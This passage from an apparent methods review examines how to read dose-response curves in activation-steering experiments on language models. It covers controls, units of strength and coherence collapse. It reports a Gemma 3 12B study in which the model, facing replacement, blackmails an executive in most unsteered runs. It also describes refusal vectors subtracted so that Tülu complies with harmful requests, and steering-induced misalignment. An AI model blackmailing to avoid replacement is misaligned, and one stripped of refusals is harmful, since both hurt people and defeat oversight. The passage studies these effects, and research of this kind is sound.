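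Since nobody knows the shape of the dose-response curve in advance, the statistician John Tukey and colleagues proposed in 1985 to run several trend tests at once and correct for the extra chances of a false alarm. Bretz and colleagues developed this into a procedure called MCP-Mod in 2005. *MCPMod* (Bornkamp, Pinheiro and Bretz, 2009) describes the steps. The analyst first lists candidate shapes, such as a straight line, a curve with a plateau and an S-shaped curve, and calculates for each shape the weights that best detect it. If the highest test score doesn't pass the corrected threshold, the analyst stops without claiming a dose-response relationship. If it does, the analyst fits the best of the significant shapes, or averages over them, and estimates quantities such as the smallest dose with a worthwhile effect.

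The version that Bornkamp and colleagues describe assumes equal noise at every dose. This is often untrue when the outcome measured is the share of answers in which a model misbehaves. With 100 answers, the standard error is about 5 percentage points when the true rate is 50%, but about 1 point when it is 1%.

Fitting a slope requires the stronger assumption that every additional unit of dose has the same effect. In the worked example, the responses at doses 0, 2 and 4 are 0%, 16% and 40%, and the best straight line rises by 10 percentage points per unit. Adding doses 8 and 16 lowers the slope to 4.6 points, because the response is approaching its ceiling. The line fitted to the first three points accounts for 99% of the variation in their responses (R² = 0.99), but a good fit over a narrow range doesn't show that the whole curve is straight.

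Fitting a full curve such as Hill's accounts for the ceiling and estimates it separately from the midpoint, but only if the formula is roughly right and the doses cover a wide enough range to show both. Bornkamp and colleagues warn that the fitting procedure may not converge when there are few doses and several parameters to estimate.

### Slopes in steering experiments

In 2024, Tan and colleagues introduced steerability, the slope that Braun uses to summarise a sweep. They found that it varied greatly between behaviours and that some behaviours could not be steered. Even where steering works on average, it can have little effect on some prompts and the opposite of the intended effect on others. An average slope near zero may therefore result from large effects that cancel out.

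In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun studied why steering is unreliable, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of questions with two possible answers. Each steering vector is an average of activation differences. Steering was more reliable when those differences pointed in similar directions and when the vector's direction clearly separated the two kinds of examples. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when no single direction captures the behaviour well.

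Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used slopes on a larger scale. They used a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they computed a vector by subtracting a model's activations on breaches of ordinary social norms from its activations on breaches of that foundation. They then steered 14 models with these vectors while the models answered a moral questionnaire, using seven doses from −0.2 to +0.2 times the typical length of the activations at the steered layer.

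In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the straight-line fits for care, fairness and sanctity had an R² above 0.97. Across all models, 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation had a positive slope with an R² of at least 0.90. Two features of the method make these results less surprising, and so weaker evidence of a causal gradient than they appear.

For each combination, Yu and colleagues chose the layer with the steepest positive slope among those with an R² of at least 0.90. The threshold was reasonable, since some early layers had steep slopes that fitted badly, but it means that the high R² values are partly a result of the selection. The scores also contained no sampling noise, because Yu and colleagues calculated them from the probabilities the model gave each possible rating. A quantity that changes smoothly looks nearly straight over a short enough range. Random vectors might therefore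 produce straight lines too, and with many layers to choose from, some of those lines would probably slope upwards. Applying the same selection to random vectors would show how steep a slope can arise by chance.

A test on other questionnaires is more convincing evidence that the content of the vectors matters. Yu and colleagues used a vector pointing from authority towards care, and used the moral questionnaire to choose the layer. They measured six scores on a separate questionnaire about personal values. Theory predicts which of these scores should rise and which should fall, and the predictions were right in 64 of 84 cases, though the cases are not all independent because some of the scores overlap. On a single question about political views, the prediction was right for only 4 of the 14 models.

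### Random directions at every dose

A smooth curve can't separate the effect of the concept from the effect of generally disturbing the model, because both grow with the steering strength. The usual control is a random vector of the same length, which produces the disturbance with almost none of the concept. In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, such as Llama-3.1-8B, typically only about 1/64 of a random vector's length lies along any one chosen direction.

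As in the sycophancy sweep, the effects of random vectors change with strength, so the experimenter has to test them at every dose. Suppose a steering vector produces harmful answers 10%, 30% and 50% of the time at strengths 2, 4 and 8, while random vectors produce them 0%, 2% and 35% of the time. Someone who tested the random vectors only at strength 4 would attribute almost all of the 50% at strength 8 to the concept. The steering vector's rate is only 15 percentage points higher than the random vectors' at that strength, down from 28 at strength 4, even though its own rate keeps rising.

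Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, included such controls when they steered a single neuron in Qwen3.5-4B to make the chat character it played emotionally distant. They found the neuron by comparing the model's activations on eight pairs of replies, each with one guarded and one eager reply. They then steered the neuron at strengths from −0.5 to +0.5, scaled relative to the size of typical activations at that layer, and did the same with one randomly chosen neuron.

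Three other language models rated the replies from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back) without knowing which condition they came from. Distance generally increased up to a dose of +0.4, with a few small reversals, then stopped increasing at +0.5, where the replies became less coherent. Replies with the random neuron mostly stayed near the baseline but collapsed at −0.5, where replies with the chosen neuron were still coherent. Testing the control only at +0.3 would not have revealed this difference.

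In a final round with new messages, Chawla and Dhiman compared the neuron with three random ones at +0.3. One rater gave an average distance of 1.17 without steering, between 1.50 and 1.83 for the random neurons, and 2.92 for the chosen neuron. The random neurons reproduced between 19% and 38% of the chosen neuron's increase over no steering. The chosen neuron scored higher than all three with every rater. With only three controls, however, an ordinary neuron would rank first a quarter of the time. With 19, it would do so once in 20 experiments. The wide gap between the scores makes luck less likely here than the ranking alone suggests.

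Chawla and Dhiman also reversed the direction of the push during conversations, which resembles the kind of experiment that Bradford Hill valued most. In 24 planned switches between warm and distant, the three raters judged that the replies moved in the planned direction 21, 19 and 18 times. With a random neuron on the same schedule, the counts were 7, 9 and 8. A general disturbance would not explain why the replies followed the sign of the dose so closely.

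### What a flat curve can mean

Concluding that a steered direction plays no causal role in a behaviour can be premature, even when the response hardly changes with the dose. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the slope for the authority vector was less than a fifth of the slope for care. Yu and colleagues then replaced the vector with the sum of the ten sparse-autoencoder features that pointed in the most similar directions, and the authority score responded clearly. The loyalty score, which had also changed little, responded more strongly as well. Yu and colleagues suggest that training had partly merged the model's representation of authority with that of ordinary social norms. If so, subtracting the activations for social norms would have removed much of the representation of authority from the vector.

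The features also disturbed the model more, lowering Llama's score on a general knowledge test by about 3.4 percentage points at the ends of the dose range, compared with at most 0.6 for the original kind of vector. Some of the steeper slope could come from this disturbance, so the features need random controls of their own. Still, the result makes it hard to take the flat curve as proof that the model's concept of authority doesn't influence its answers.

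Extracting the vector again with differently worded prompts may not rule out a bad vector. Braun compared seven types of prompt and found that the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Behaviours hard to steer with one type also tended to be hard to steer with the others. A different extraction method, such as the sparse features, is a more informative check.

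The range may also be too narrow. Yu and colleagues stopped at 0.2 to protect the models' general abilities. At −0.4, one model's general knowledge score fell by 5.2 percentage points. Any response that starts above 0.2 would look flat in their sweep. The curve in the worked example would also look flat if the sweep stopped at a dose of 0.4.

To argue that a direction has no causal role, an experimenter should first show that the response has room to change and that the same setup detects an effect with another vector. They should then continue the sweep until random vectors of the same length begin to disrupt the model, and check the slope for each prompt in case opposite effects cancel out. If the curve is still flat, the direction probably has little influence on that behaviour at the layer tested, but the model may represent the same concept in another direction or at another layer.

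## Whether steering strength is a dose at all

The steering curves so far plot steering strength where a pharmacologist would plot the amount of a drug. On the sceptical view, the two aren't comparable. Five milligrams of a drug is the same amount in every laboratory, but how much a steering strength of 5 changes the activations depends on the vector's length, and the effect of that change depends on the layer and the model.

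### Vector length, layer and model

A long vector can look more potent than it is. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) computed refusal vectors from several safety datasets and added them to the activations of an open model, Tülu-3-8B. Some test questions were harmless but sounded dangerous, such as "What is an execution?". The experimenters first rescaled every vector to the same length. On this scale, the vectors from the WildJailbreak and Do-Not-Answer datasets both made the model refuse at a median dose of 3.

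Before rescaling, the WildJailbreak vector was about twice as long as the Do-Not-Answer vector (5.90 against 2.83). Anyone using the original vectors would have needed a strength of 0.69 for WildJailbreak and 1.44 for Do-Not-Answer, and might have concluded that the WildJailbreak direction was twice as potent. These medians come from whole-number doses, so they could hide a small real difference, but the twofold gap is due entirely to vector length.

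The two vectors differ in efficacy, and rescaling can't remove that difference. Bodin and colleagues also subtracted the vectors to make Tülu comply with harmful requests. The WildJailbreak vector worked at some dose on 92% of the requests that the model otherwise refused, while the Do-Not-Answer vector worked on only 46%.

Strengths can differ even more between models. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports steering strengths of 8 to 14 for a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 for a Gemma model, using the same procedure. It attributes the gap mainly to different conventions for vector length, but its formula divides each vector by its own length, so the strength already equals the length of the vector added to the activations. Larger activations in Gemma seem a likelier explanation.

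A common remedy, as in the sweep on moral foundations, is to express the push as a fraction of the activations' length. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines the relative strength as

η = length of the added vector ÷ average length of the unsteered activations at that layer

If the steering vector has length 4, the strength is 5 and the activations have an average length of 100, then η = 4 × 5 / 100 = 0.2. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses the same kind of fraction because activations tend to be longer in larger models, which makes a push of fixed length relatively weaker.

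The relative strength, η, does predict some effects. Raj steered four models towards and away from seven behaviours, choosing strengths that limited the drop in performance on three benchmarks. Across these interventions, η had a rank correlation of 0.82 with how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary text.

However, the same η can have different effects at different depths. Raj also applied an η of 0.2 at seven depths and measured how much each vector changed the other six behaviours. The average change was about 3.6 percentage points 42% of the way through the model, but only 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a given coefficient produced a push proportional to the length of the activations, which rose from about 75 at layer 22 of a small model to 188 at layer 24. The push was therefore the same fraction of the activations at both layers,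 yet the output became incoherent at layer 24.

Milligrams are a meaningful unit even though drugs differ in potency too. The choice of unit also doesn't affect the main features of a curve measured with one vector at one layer. In the first worked example, doubling the vector's length would halve the midpoint from 4 to 2 but leave the ceiling at 80% and the Hill coefficient at 2.

### One number, two changes

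Better units don't help if a single number controls two changes. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) point out in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* that adding a vector both turns the activation and changes its length. They measure direction by the activation's alignment with the concept, which is the cosine of the angle between the two. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

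Suppose that an activation has length r and alignment c, and that the steering vector has length one. Steering at strength α then gives

new length = √(r² + 2αrc + α²)

new alignment = (rc + α) ÷ new length

The table shows what a strength of 7.5 does to three activations.

| Length before | Alignment before | Alignment after | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.60 | +25% |
| 20 | 0 | 0.35 | +7% |
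| 10 | −0.6 | 0.18 | −19% |

The same strength lengthens two of the activations and shortens the third. The experimenter would need a strength of 15 to bring the second activation to an alignment of 0.60 as well.

Aparin and Gaintseva found that changing the length of a model's activations affects the model differently from changing their direction. They trained simple classifiers to detect concepts such as truthfulness and sentiment from the activations of seven models. Rescaling every activation to the same length barely reduced accuracy, while classifiers that used only the length performed near chance, so the activations encoded the concepts mainly in their direction.

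Next, they turned every activation to an alignment of 0.7 and varied only its length. Making the activations 20% longer than before steering, rather than keeping their original length, reduced perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) by a factor of about 1.8. Scores for the intended behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Two interventions could therefore have nearly the same effect on the intended behaviour but damage the model to very different degrees.

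Another of their comparisons weakens the objection for ordinary steering. When they added a vector at a fixed strength and then rescaled each activation to its original length, the model behaved much as it did without the rescaling. The change in length seems to matter less there than the fact that the vector turns some activations more than others. In the six chat-tuned models, the standard deviation of the activations' length during generation was 11% to 21% of the average, compared with 90% in the one model without such tuning.

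*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reduces the unevenness by making each push a fixed fraction of the activation it changes. This would remove the difference between the first two rows of the table, but not between the first and third, which start with different alignments. Even with ordinary steering, a higher α turns any given activation further towards the concept, so α puts pushes in the right order even though it doesn't measure the angle.

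### The dose that flips an answer

Even with one model and one vector, the effect of a given strength also varies by request. Bodin and colleagues recorded the lowest dose at which each answer flipped, from refusal to compliance or the reverse. When they added a vector computed from all their datasets combined, Tülu began to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones at a median dose of 1, but ordinary requests only at 5. When they subtracted the vector, Tülu began to comply with a request about ruining someone's career with slander at 3.5. It began to comply with a request for hate mail at 7.5, and by 8 its answer had become repetitive.

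Patients also differ in how much of a drug they need, so this variation is compatible with strength being a dose, but it does affect what the average curve means. Bodin and colleagues always used the model's most probable next token, so each request had only one answer at each dose. As the dose rose from 0 to 2, 4 and 6, the share of harmful requests that Tülu complied with on one benchmark rose from 3% to 10%, 38% and 79%. The share rose smoothly because Tülu started complying with different requests at different doses, not because its chance of complying with each request gradually increased.

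### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues reply to the sceptics by deriving the shape of the curve from their simplified language model. Its vocabulary is divided into separate groups of tokens, the words or word pieces that a model produces one at a time. Each group stands for one concept, such as lower-case letters or capitals, and each context contains tokens from only one group. The chance of a given next token depends only on whether it belongs to the context's group, and is higher if it does.

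Instead of the usual layers, the simplified model has a separate vector for each context, which training can set freely. A single matrix converts that vector into logits, the scores that determine next-token probabilities. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The steering vector is the usual difference between the average vectors for contexts with and without the target concept.

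Under these assumptions, each unit of strength changes the logit of token z by a fixed amount M(z), apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens and cancels out. M(z) is the token's average log-probability in the contexts with the concept minus its average in the others. If p(z) is the token's probability before steering, its probability at strength α is

p(z) × e^(αM(z)) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all tokens

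Strength therefore matters only through the product αM(z), so the natural unit of dose in this model is the change in the logits.

The theory also explains why prompts flip at different doses. Suppose the model either refuses or complies, and each unit of strength raises the logit for complying by 1 relative to the logit for refusing. A prompt that the model refuses 95% of the time without steering flips at a strength of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9, and one that it refuses 99.9% of the time flips at 6.9. The second prompt needs a higher dose only because its logits start further apart.

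#### Three competing outputs

A probability can rise and then fall as steering strength increases. Suppose three possible outputs start with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and each unit of strength changes their logits by 2, 1 and −1. At strength 1, the three terms in the formula are 0.1 × e² = 0.739, 0.3 × e = 0.815 and 0.6 × e⁻¹ = 0.221. They add up to 1.775, so the probability of the middle output rises from 0.3 to 0.815/1.775 = 0.46.

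| Strength | First output | Middle output | Last output | First and middle together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 45.9% | 12.4% | 87.6% |
| 2 | 70.4% | 28.6% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 86.9% | 13.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The middle output first gains probability from the last one and then loses it to the first, even though its logit increases steadily and nothing in the model has broken. Comparing only strengths 0 and 2 would miss the peak.

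An output gains probability as long as its logit rises faster than the average rate across all outputs, weighted by their current probabilities. At strength 0 this average is 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.1, below the middle output's rate of 1. The average increases as faster-rising outputs gain probability, and it reaches 1 at a strength of 0.83, where the middle output peaks at 46.6%.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as steering strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a single peak and then falls. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M(z), whose probability keeps rising, and those with the lowest, whose probability keeps falling. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens that belong to it.

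#### The concept as a whole and the damage

The last column of the table gives the probability of the target concept if the first and middle outputs both express it. This probability keeps rising even while the probability of one of the two outputs falls. The theory predicts this rise for any target concept, along an S-shaped curve that levels off near 100%. For most other concepts, the formula gives a probability that approaches zero at large strengths in either direction, although the accompanying discussion describes this as a return to the unsteered value.

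The theory also predicts how steering affects the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. When the steering strength α is near zero, the loss increases by half the variance of M(z) times α², averaged over contexts. The increase has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum loss, so a small push in either direction raises it.

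In the example, the variance is (0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 1) − 0.1² = 1.29, so the loss rises by about 0.645α² for small α. The exact increase is 0.0066 at strength 0.1 and 0.0268 at strength 0.2, about four times as much. This approximation fails at higher strengths, where doubling the strength from 2 to 4 multiplies the increase by only about 2.7.

#### The limit in a real model

Unlike the simplified model, real language models use layer normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size before each layer uses them and again before the model computes its logits. In the earlier toy example, a strength of 2 gave the activations (4, 5). A strength of 20 would give (40, 5), and 200 would give (400, 5). If normalisation reduces each to length one, they become about (0.62, 0.78), (0.99, 0.12) and (1.00, 0.01), so increasing the strength from 20 to 200 hardly changes what the next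 layer receives.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as steering strength increases, the output probabilities of such a model approach a limit that depends on the steering vector but not on the prompt, so the loss levels off. A plateau at very high strength can therefore mean that the prompt no longer affects the output, which is different from a drug reaching its full effect.

#### Tests on eleven models

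They tested the predictions on models ranging from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to one with 8 billion, using 12 concepts such as joy, evil and lying. For each model, they tracked the tokens that were most probable at a very high strength. As strength increased, the probabilities of most of these tokens rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. The loss on a million tokens of web text had the predicted U-shape around zero strength and levelled off far from zero.

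The S-shaped curve for the target concept was less reliable. For each strength, the experimenters collected 32 answers to each of 12 prompts and used another language model to judge whether the concept was present. The curve was less clean for difficult concepts such as lying and when they steered early layers. In one case, the measured presence of evil rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise occurred largely because the judging model counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving it stricter instructions removed much of that rise.

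The evidence also supports the proposed mechanism less well than it supports the shape of the curves. The theory predicts that the tokens that dominate at high strength will be those with extreme values of M(z). This was true at the final layer but generally not at intermediate layers. Experimenters usually steer intermediate layers, and later layers can transform the change before it reaches the output, so the logits need not change at a constant rate.

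The theory covers only the next token, but lying or refusing usually takes a whole answer, in which each token influences the ones after it. It also leaves out contexts that mix several concepts, and concepts that don't correspond to a set of words. It supports treating strength as a dose with a predictable curve within one model, but it doesn't supply a strength that works across models or justify comparing a strength of 5 in one study with a strength of 5 in another.

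### Reporting strength so that studies are comparable

The most useful report gives the raw strength, the length of the vector, the typical length of the activations, and the layer and tokens at which the experimenter adds the vector, so that readers can convert between units. Without these details, even a standardised dose can mislead. Bodin and colleagues state their doses on a scale based on a different layer from the one they steered, so a stated dose of 5 is a push of length 6.8 in Tülu and 5.7 in Llama.

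Another natural unit is the full difference between the two averages that define the vector. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of steering in a model that reads images and text, explains why the activation's length can be too large a unit. The activations had average lengths of 244 to 391 and the vectors had lengths of 33 to 59, so a push as long as the activation would have been about seven times larger than any contrast in the data. One full difference was therefore an η of about 1/7. Using the difference as the unit shows how far a push goes beyond the contrasts in the data, while η is easier to compare across vectors.

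Some methods rotate the activation instead of adding a vector, so they have an angle rather than a coefficient α. Aparin and Gaintseva compared such methods with ordinary steering by adjusting each method until all produced the same average alignment with the concept. Readers can make this comparison when a study reports both the alignment and the change in the activation's length.

Experimenters can also match interventions by how much they disturb the model. Raj adjusted random vectors until they changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the steering vectors did. The steering vectors shifted the intended behaviour by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the matched random vectors left it almost unchanged. This matching takes extra model runs and depends on the choice of unrelated prompts, but it doesn't require a common unit of strength.

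## Why behaviour falls at high strength: a changed choice or a broken model

When a behaviour becomes less common at high steering strength, the model may still be writing sensible text but doing something else instead. Or the steering may have damaged the model so much that it can no longer write anything that would count as the behaviour, in which case the fall only shows how much disturbance the model can tolerate. The difference matters for safety because a model too damaged to write a threat can look harmless.

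The two are easy to confuse because experimenters usually count a garbled answer as an answer without the behaviour. The measured rate is then

measured rate = share of answers that are coherent × rate among coherent answers

If 90% of a model's coherent answers contain a lie but only 10% of its answers are coherent, the measured rate of lying is 9%. The measured rate can fall even as lying becomes more common among coherent answers. But a fall doesn't prove that the model has broken, because competition between outputs can make the rate peak and then fall in a working model.

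### Blackmail in Gemma 3 12B

In a 2026 experiment on Google's Gemma 3 12B, the same steering vector eliminated blackmail both by changing the model's choice and by breaking the model. The model played an AI assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that an executive is having an affair. Without steering, it used the affair as blackmail in about two-thirds of runs and wrote only honest emails in the rest. The experimenter computed the vector from 20 pairs of sentences, with each pair describing one situation in desperate and in calm terms. Positive strengths pushed the model towards desperation and negative ones towards calm. The experimenter graded the outputs for blackmail and coherence.

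| Strength | Blackmail | Coherent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0% | 73% |
| −1 | 13% | 100% |
| 0 | 67% | 100% |
| +1 | 80% | 80% |
| +2 | 0% | 7% |

From −2 to +1, blackmail became more common with every step towards desperation, but at +2 the model could hardly write an email of any kind. Someone who compared only 0 with +2 would see blackmail fall from 67% to zero and wrongly conclude that desperation prevents it.

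Blackmail is also at zero at −2, but most of the text there still makes sense. The broken outputs at either strength could have hidden some blackmail. If none of them would have contained it, the rate is 0% in both cases. If all of them would have, the rate is 27% at −2 and 93% at +2. Even 27% is far below 67%, so calm changed what the model did at −2. The result at +2 is compatible with almost any rate.

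Each setting had only 15 to 20 runs. The percentages in the table fit 15 runs, which would mean blackmail occurred in 2 runs at −1, 10 at 0 and 12 at +1. If calm had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 2 and 10 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If desperation had no effect, a rise at least as large as the one from 10 to 12 would occur by chance about a third of the time. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that calm reduces blackmail, but only weak evidence that adding desperation to the unsteered model increases it.

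#### Random directions and ablation

The experimenter also tested four random vectors of the same length at strength 2. None of them produced any coherent output, so their blackmail rate of zero is uninformative. An equally long push towards calm left 73% of outputs coherent, so the loss of blackmail there was not just a general effect of pushing that hard. The push towards desperation disrupted coherence almost as much as a random one. There was no random control at strength 1, where calm had its cleanest effect.

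Before trying emotions, the experimenter had looked for a direction that represents the decision itself. A simple classifier could tell which runs were about to end in blackmail, but only at the end of the model's reasoning, where it scored about 0.74 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Across three layers, steering against this direction lowered blackmail from 67% to between 53% and 60%, which is within the noise. An earlier version of the test had seemed to suppress blackmail, but a random vector of the same length suppressed it just as much.

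The experimenter then ablated the decision direction at all 48 layers by subtracting the part of every activation that lay along it. Blackmail fell to 0%, but all 15 outputs were the same few junk tokens repeated until the length limit, so the 0% is not evidence that the model chose differently. Ablating a random direction also broke the model in three out of five attempts. The experimenter tested only full ablation. Removing a quarter or half of the direction first could have shown whether blackmail fell before the text broke down.

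The desperation and decision directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, yet only the desperation direction steered the model. The experimenter suggests that the emotional part of the vector may cause the effect, but the two tests also used different layers and scales. The experimenter was about 80% confident that the steering effect was real and only 50% confident in this interpretation.

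### Peaks in traits and tool use

Peaks like the one in Gemma appear for many behaviours. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 of them, including personality traits, deception, talking like a pirate and imitating Marie Curie. They used strengths from 1 to 20, and a second language model scored each answer for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. The trait score typically followed an inverted U, rising at low strengths and declining at higher ones. Coherence and relevance fell as strength increased, and were close to zero at the highest strengths.

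This makes a broken model the more likely explanation for the decline. A response has to be somewhat coherent to be recognisable as a pirate's or a manipulator's, and so to score highly on that trait. The minority of behaviours that kept benefiting from stronger steering support this explanation. They were mostly matters of style or formatting, such as putting double spaces between words, which a model can do even when the text makes no sense.

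The peak's position can also depend on how the experimenter computes the vector, so a peak at strength 4 is not a fixed property of the persona. For a vegan persona, vectors computed from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those computed from more examples kept improving at higher strengths.

Yap found three patterns among five vectors in a Qwen model as strength increased. The effects of the autonomy and deference vectors grew and then collapsed. Eagerness to use tools seemed to dip before it rose sharply. The persistence and risk-taking vectors only suppressed the model's usual behaviour of asking the user for help. The autonomy results, averaged over 50 runs at each strength, show how a collapse can be mistaken for success.

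| Strength | Questions to the user | Other tool calls | Runs with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

At strength 2 the model asked fewer questions and acted more, as one would expect of a more autonomous agent. At strength 5 it neither asked nor acted. Questions fell by 0.76 standard deviations at strength 2 and by 0.89 at strength 5, and both falls were highly significant. An experimenter who counted only questions would therefore choose strength 5, where the model had stopped working.

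The same problem affects Yap's autonomy score, which counts a run as autonomous if the model asks the user nothing. At strength 2, the vectors for persistence and risk-taking raised this score by 1.29 standard deviations, more than the autonomy vector did (0.94). They raised the number of other tool calls by only about 0.25, so much of their apparent autonomy was inactivity. Measuring what replaces a behaviour is an easy way to detect this.

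Tool use dipped at strength 2, where more runs than usual had no tool call. But the runs that did use tools averaged more calls at each step, rising from about 2.2 without steering to 3.1, 4.3 and 5.8 at strengths 1, 2 and 3. Yap attributes the dip to unstable formatting. If that is right, steering pushed the model steadily harder towards tools, but at strength 2 the model often failed to write a valid call.

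### Self-correction under steering

Some behaviours peak at intermediate strength because they need both a disturbance and a working model. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards topics unrelated to the question. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities and steered it towards body positions, it began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better answer, although the steering was still on.

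Llama-3.3-70B restarted in this way in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved in less than 1%. McKenzie and colleagues found no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering.

For each topic, they found the strength at which first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. They then tested ten strengths around these thresholds, using the same strength for all topics each time. Successful corrections peaked slightly below the average threshold. Lower strengths left little to correct, and higher ones made the text repetitive.

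A simple calculation shows how this produces a peak. Suppose three increasing strengths derail 10%, 50% and 90% of answers, and the model recovers from 40%, 20% and 2% of those derailments. The rate of successful correction is then 4%, 10% and 1.8%. It peaks at the middle strength, although derailment steadily becomes more common and recovery less so.

Another test supports this explanation for the fall. McKenzie and colleagues had the model continue an answer that had already gone off topic. Without steering, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of the restarts improved the answer. With steering, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and only about half of the restarts helped. Steering therefore weakens the model's ability to correct itself as well as pushing it off topic.

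The position of the peak is less certain than the explanation. Each strength had about 226 answers, and successful corrections peaked at 1.0%, or roughly two answers. Restarts of any kind peaked at 2.7%, or about six answers. Both rates are lower than in the main experiment because the same strength is too weak for some topics and too strong for others, so pooling the topics flattens the peak.

McKenzie and colleagues also ran an ablation that passed the check Gemma's ablation failed. When they set 26 internal features linked to self-correction to zero, restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5%. The average score of first attempts hardly changed (26.3 before, 27.4 after), so the model was answering about as well as before. Removing random features did not reduce restarts.

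### A curve fitted past the collapse

A breakdown can also corrupt the quantities that experimenters calculate from a whole curve. For example, in one of the two cases that Pinto excluded from the comparison of chat and agents, Pinto pushed OLMo-2-7B towards refusing requests. In the agent, the response reached 0.995 at dose 30, close to its maximum, then fell to −0.005 at the next dose, 43. Only 23% of the outputs were coherent at dose 30, and 1% at dose 43.

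The S-shaped formula that Pinto used can rise or fall but can't do both. The fitting program produced a falling curve that started at 0.73, ended at zero and had its midpoint at 37.1. That midpoint was the dose at which the outputs collapsed, not where the model began to refuse. Since the midpoint in chat was 16.7, the agent seemed to need 20.4 more units of steering, which would have been the largest upward shift in the study.

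A simpler measure, the dose at which the response first crosses one half, gave a shift of 3.6 units in the opposite direction. Pinto doesn't treat that figure as correct either, because the curve is too damaged to identify any shift from it. Pinto excluded the case under a rule set beforehand, which rejects any case with a midpoint above the dose at which the steering vector stops separating chat from agent better than random vectors do. The exclusion is more credible because it weakened Pinto's own claim that the midpoint can move in either direction.

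The two measures disagreed about the direction of the shift in both excluded cases and in none of the six that Pinto kept. Eight cases give only modest support for the rule, but comparing a fitted midpoint with the raw data takes almost no effort and would have caught this error.

### Coherence as a second outcome

The basic check is to measure coherence at every dose and report it next to the behaviour. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) does this for Qwen3.5-27B, steered while it answered 313 harmful requests. Misalignment was low under weak steering and low again under strong steering, but only 20% of the answers passed the coherence check at strength 3, and about 1% at strength 5. The experimenters warn against reading the garbled outputs as refusals.

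They also included incoherent answers in the total when calculating rates. Excluding those answers gives a different curve, as a made-up example with 100 answers at each strength shows.

| Strength | Coherent answers | Harmful answers | Harmful share of coherent answers | Range if broken answers could be either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 50 | 35 | 70% | 35–85% |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 8–98% |

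Harmful behaviour falls from 40% to 8% of all answers, but doubles as a share of coherent answers. The second figure is closer to what people usually mean by the model's choice, but it can also mislead, because the answers that stay coherent under a strong intervention are not a random sample. They may come from prompts on which the intervention has the least effect, or from questions that need only a short reply. The range in the last column shows how much the result depends on the answers excluded as incoherent. By strength 3, that range is too wide to support either reading.

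#### What dropping unreadable answers does

In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, Fan (2026) analysed only the model's readable answers. Fan had Llama-3.1-8B fill in questionnaires in the role of 100 people while steering it towards gratitude. A second language model extracted the ratings, and Fan retried failed answers before excluding them. At the four steering strengths, 100%, 100%, 97% and 72% of the answers were readable. In a similar experiment on feeling a lack of control, the figures were 97%, 93%, 91% and 77%.

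Average gratitude, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.72 at the third strength and 6.19 at the fourth. But 28 of the 100 people had no usable answer at the fourth strength. If those 28 had averaged about 4.5, the overall average would still have been 5.72, so it's unclear whether gratitude was still rising.

The missing data are a serious problem for the previous conclusion, but they barely affect Fan's finding that the strongest steering had more effect than a writing task. When the unsteered model, in the same roles, first wrote about a time when it felt grateful, the average was 4.85. For the strongest steering to have had no more effect than that, the 28 missing people would have had to average 1.4, close to the bottom of the scale.

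Fan compared the same people across conditions, so losing some of them does not directly distort the comparison. The result still applies only to the people whose answers remained readable. Fan also treats the share of readable answers as a warning sign, because it fell as strength increased in both experiments.

### Willingness and discrimination

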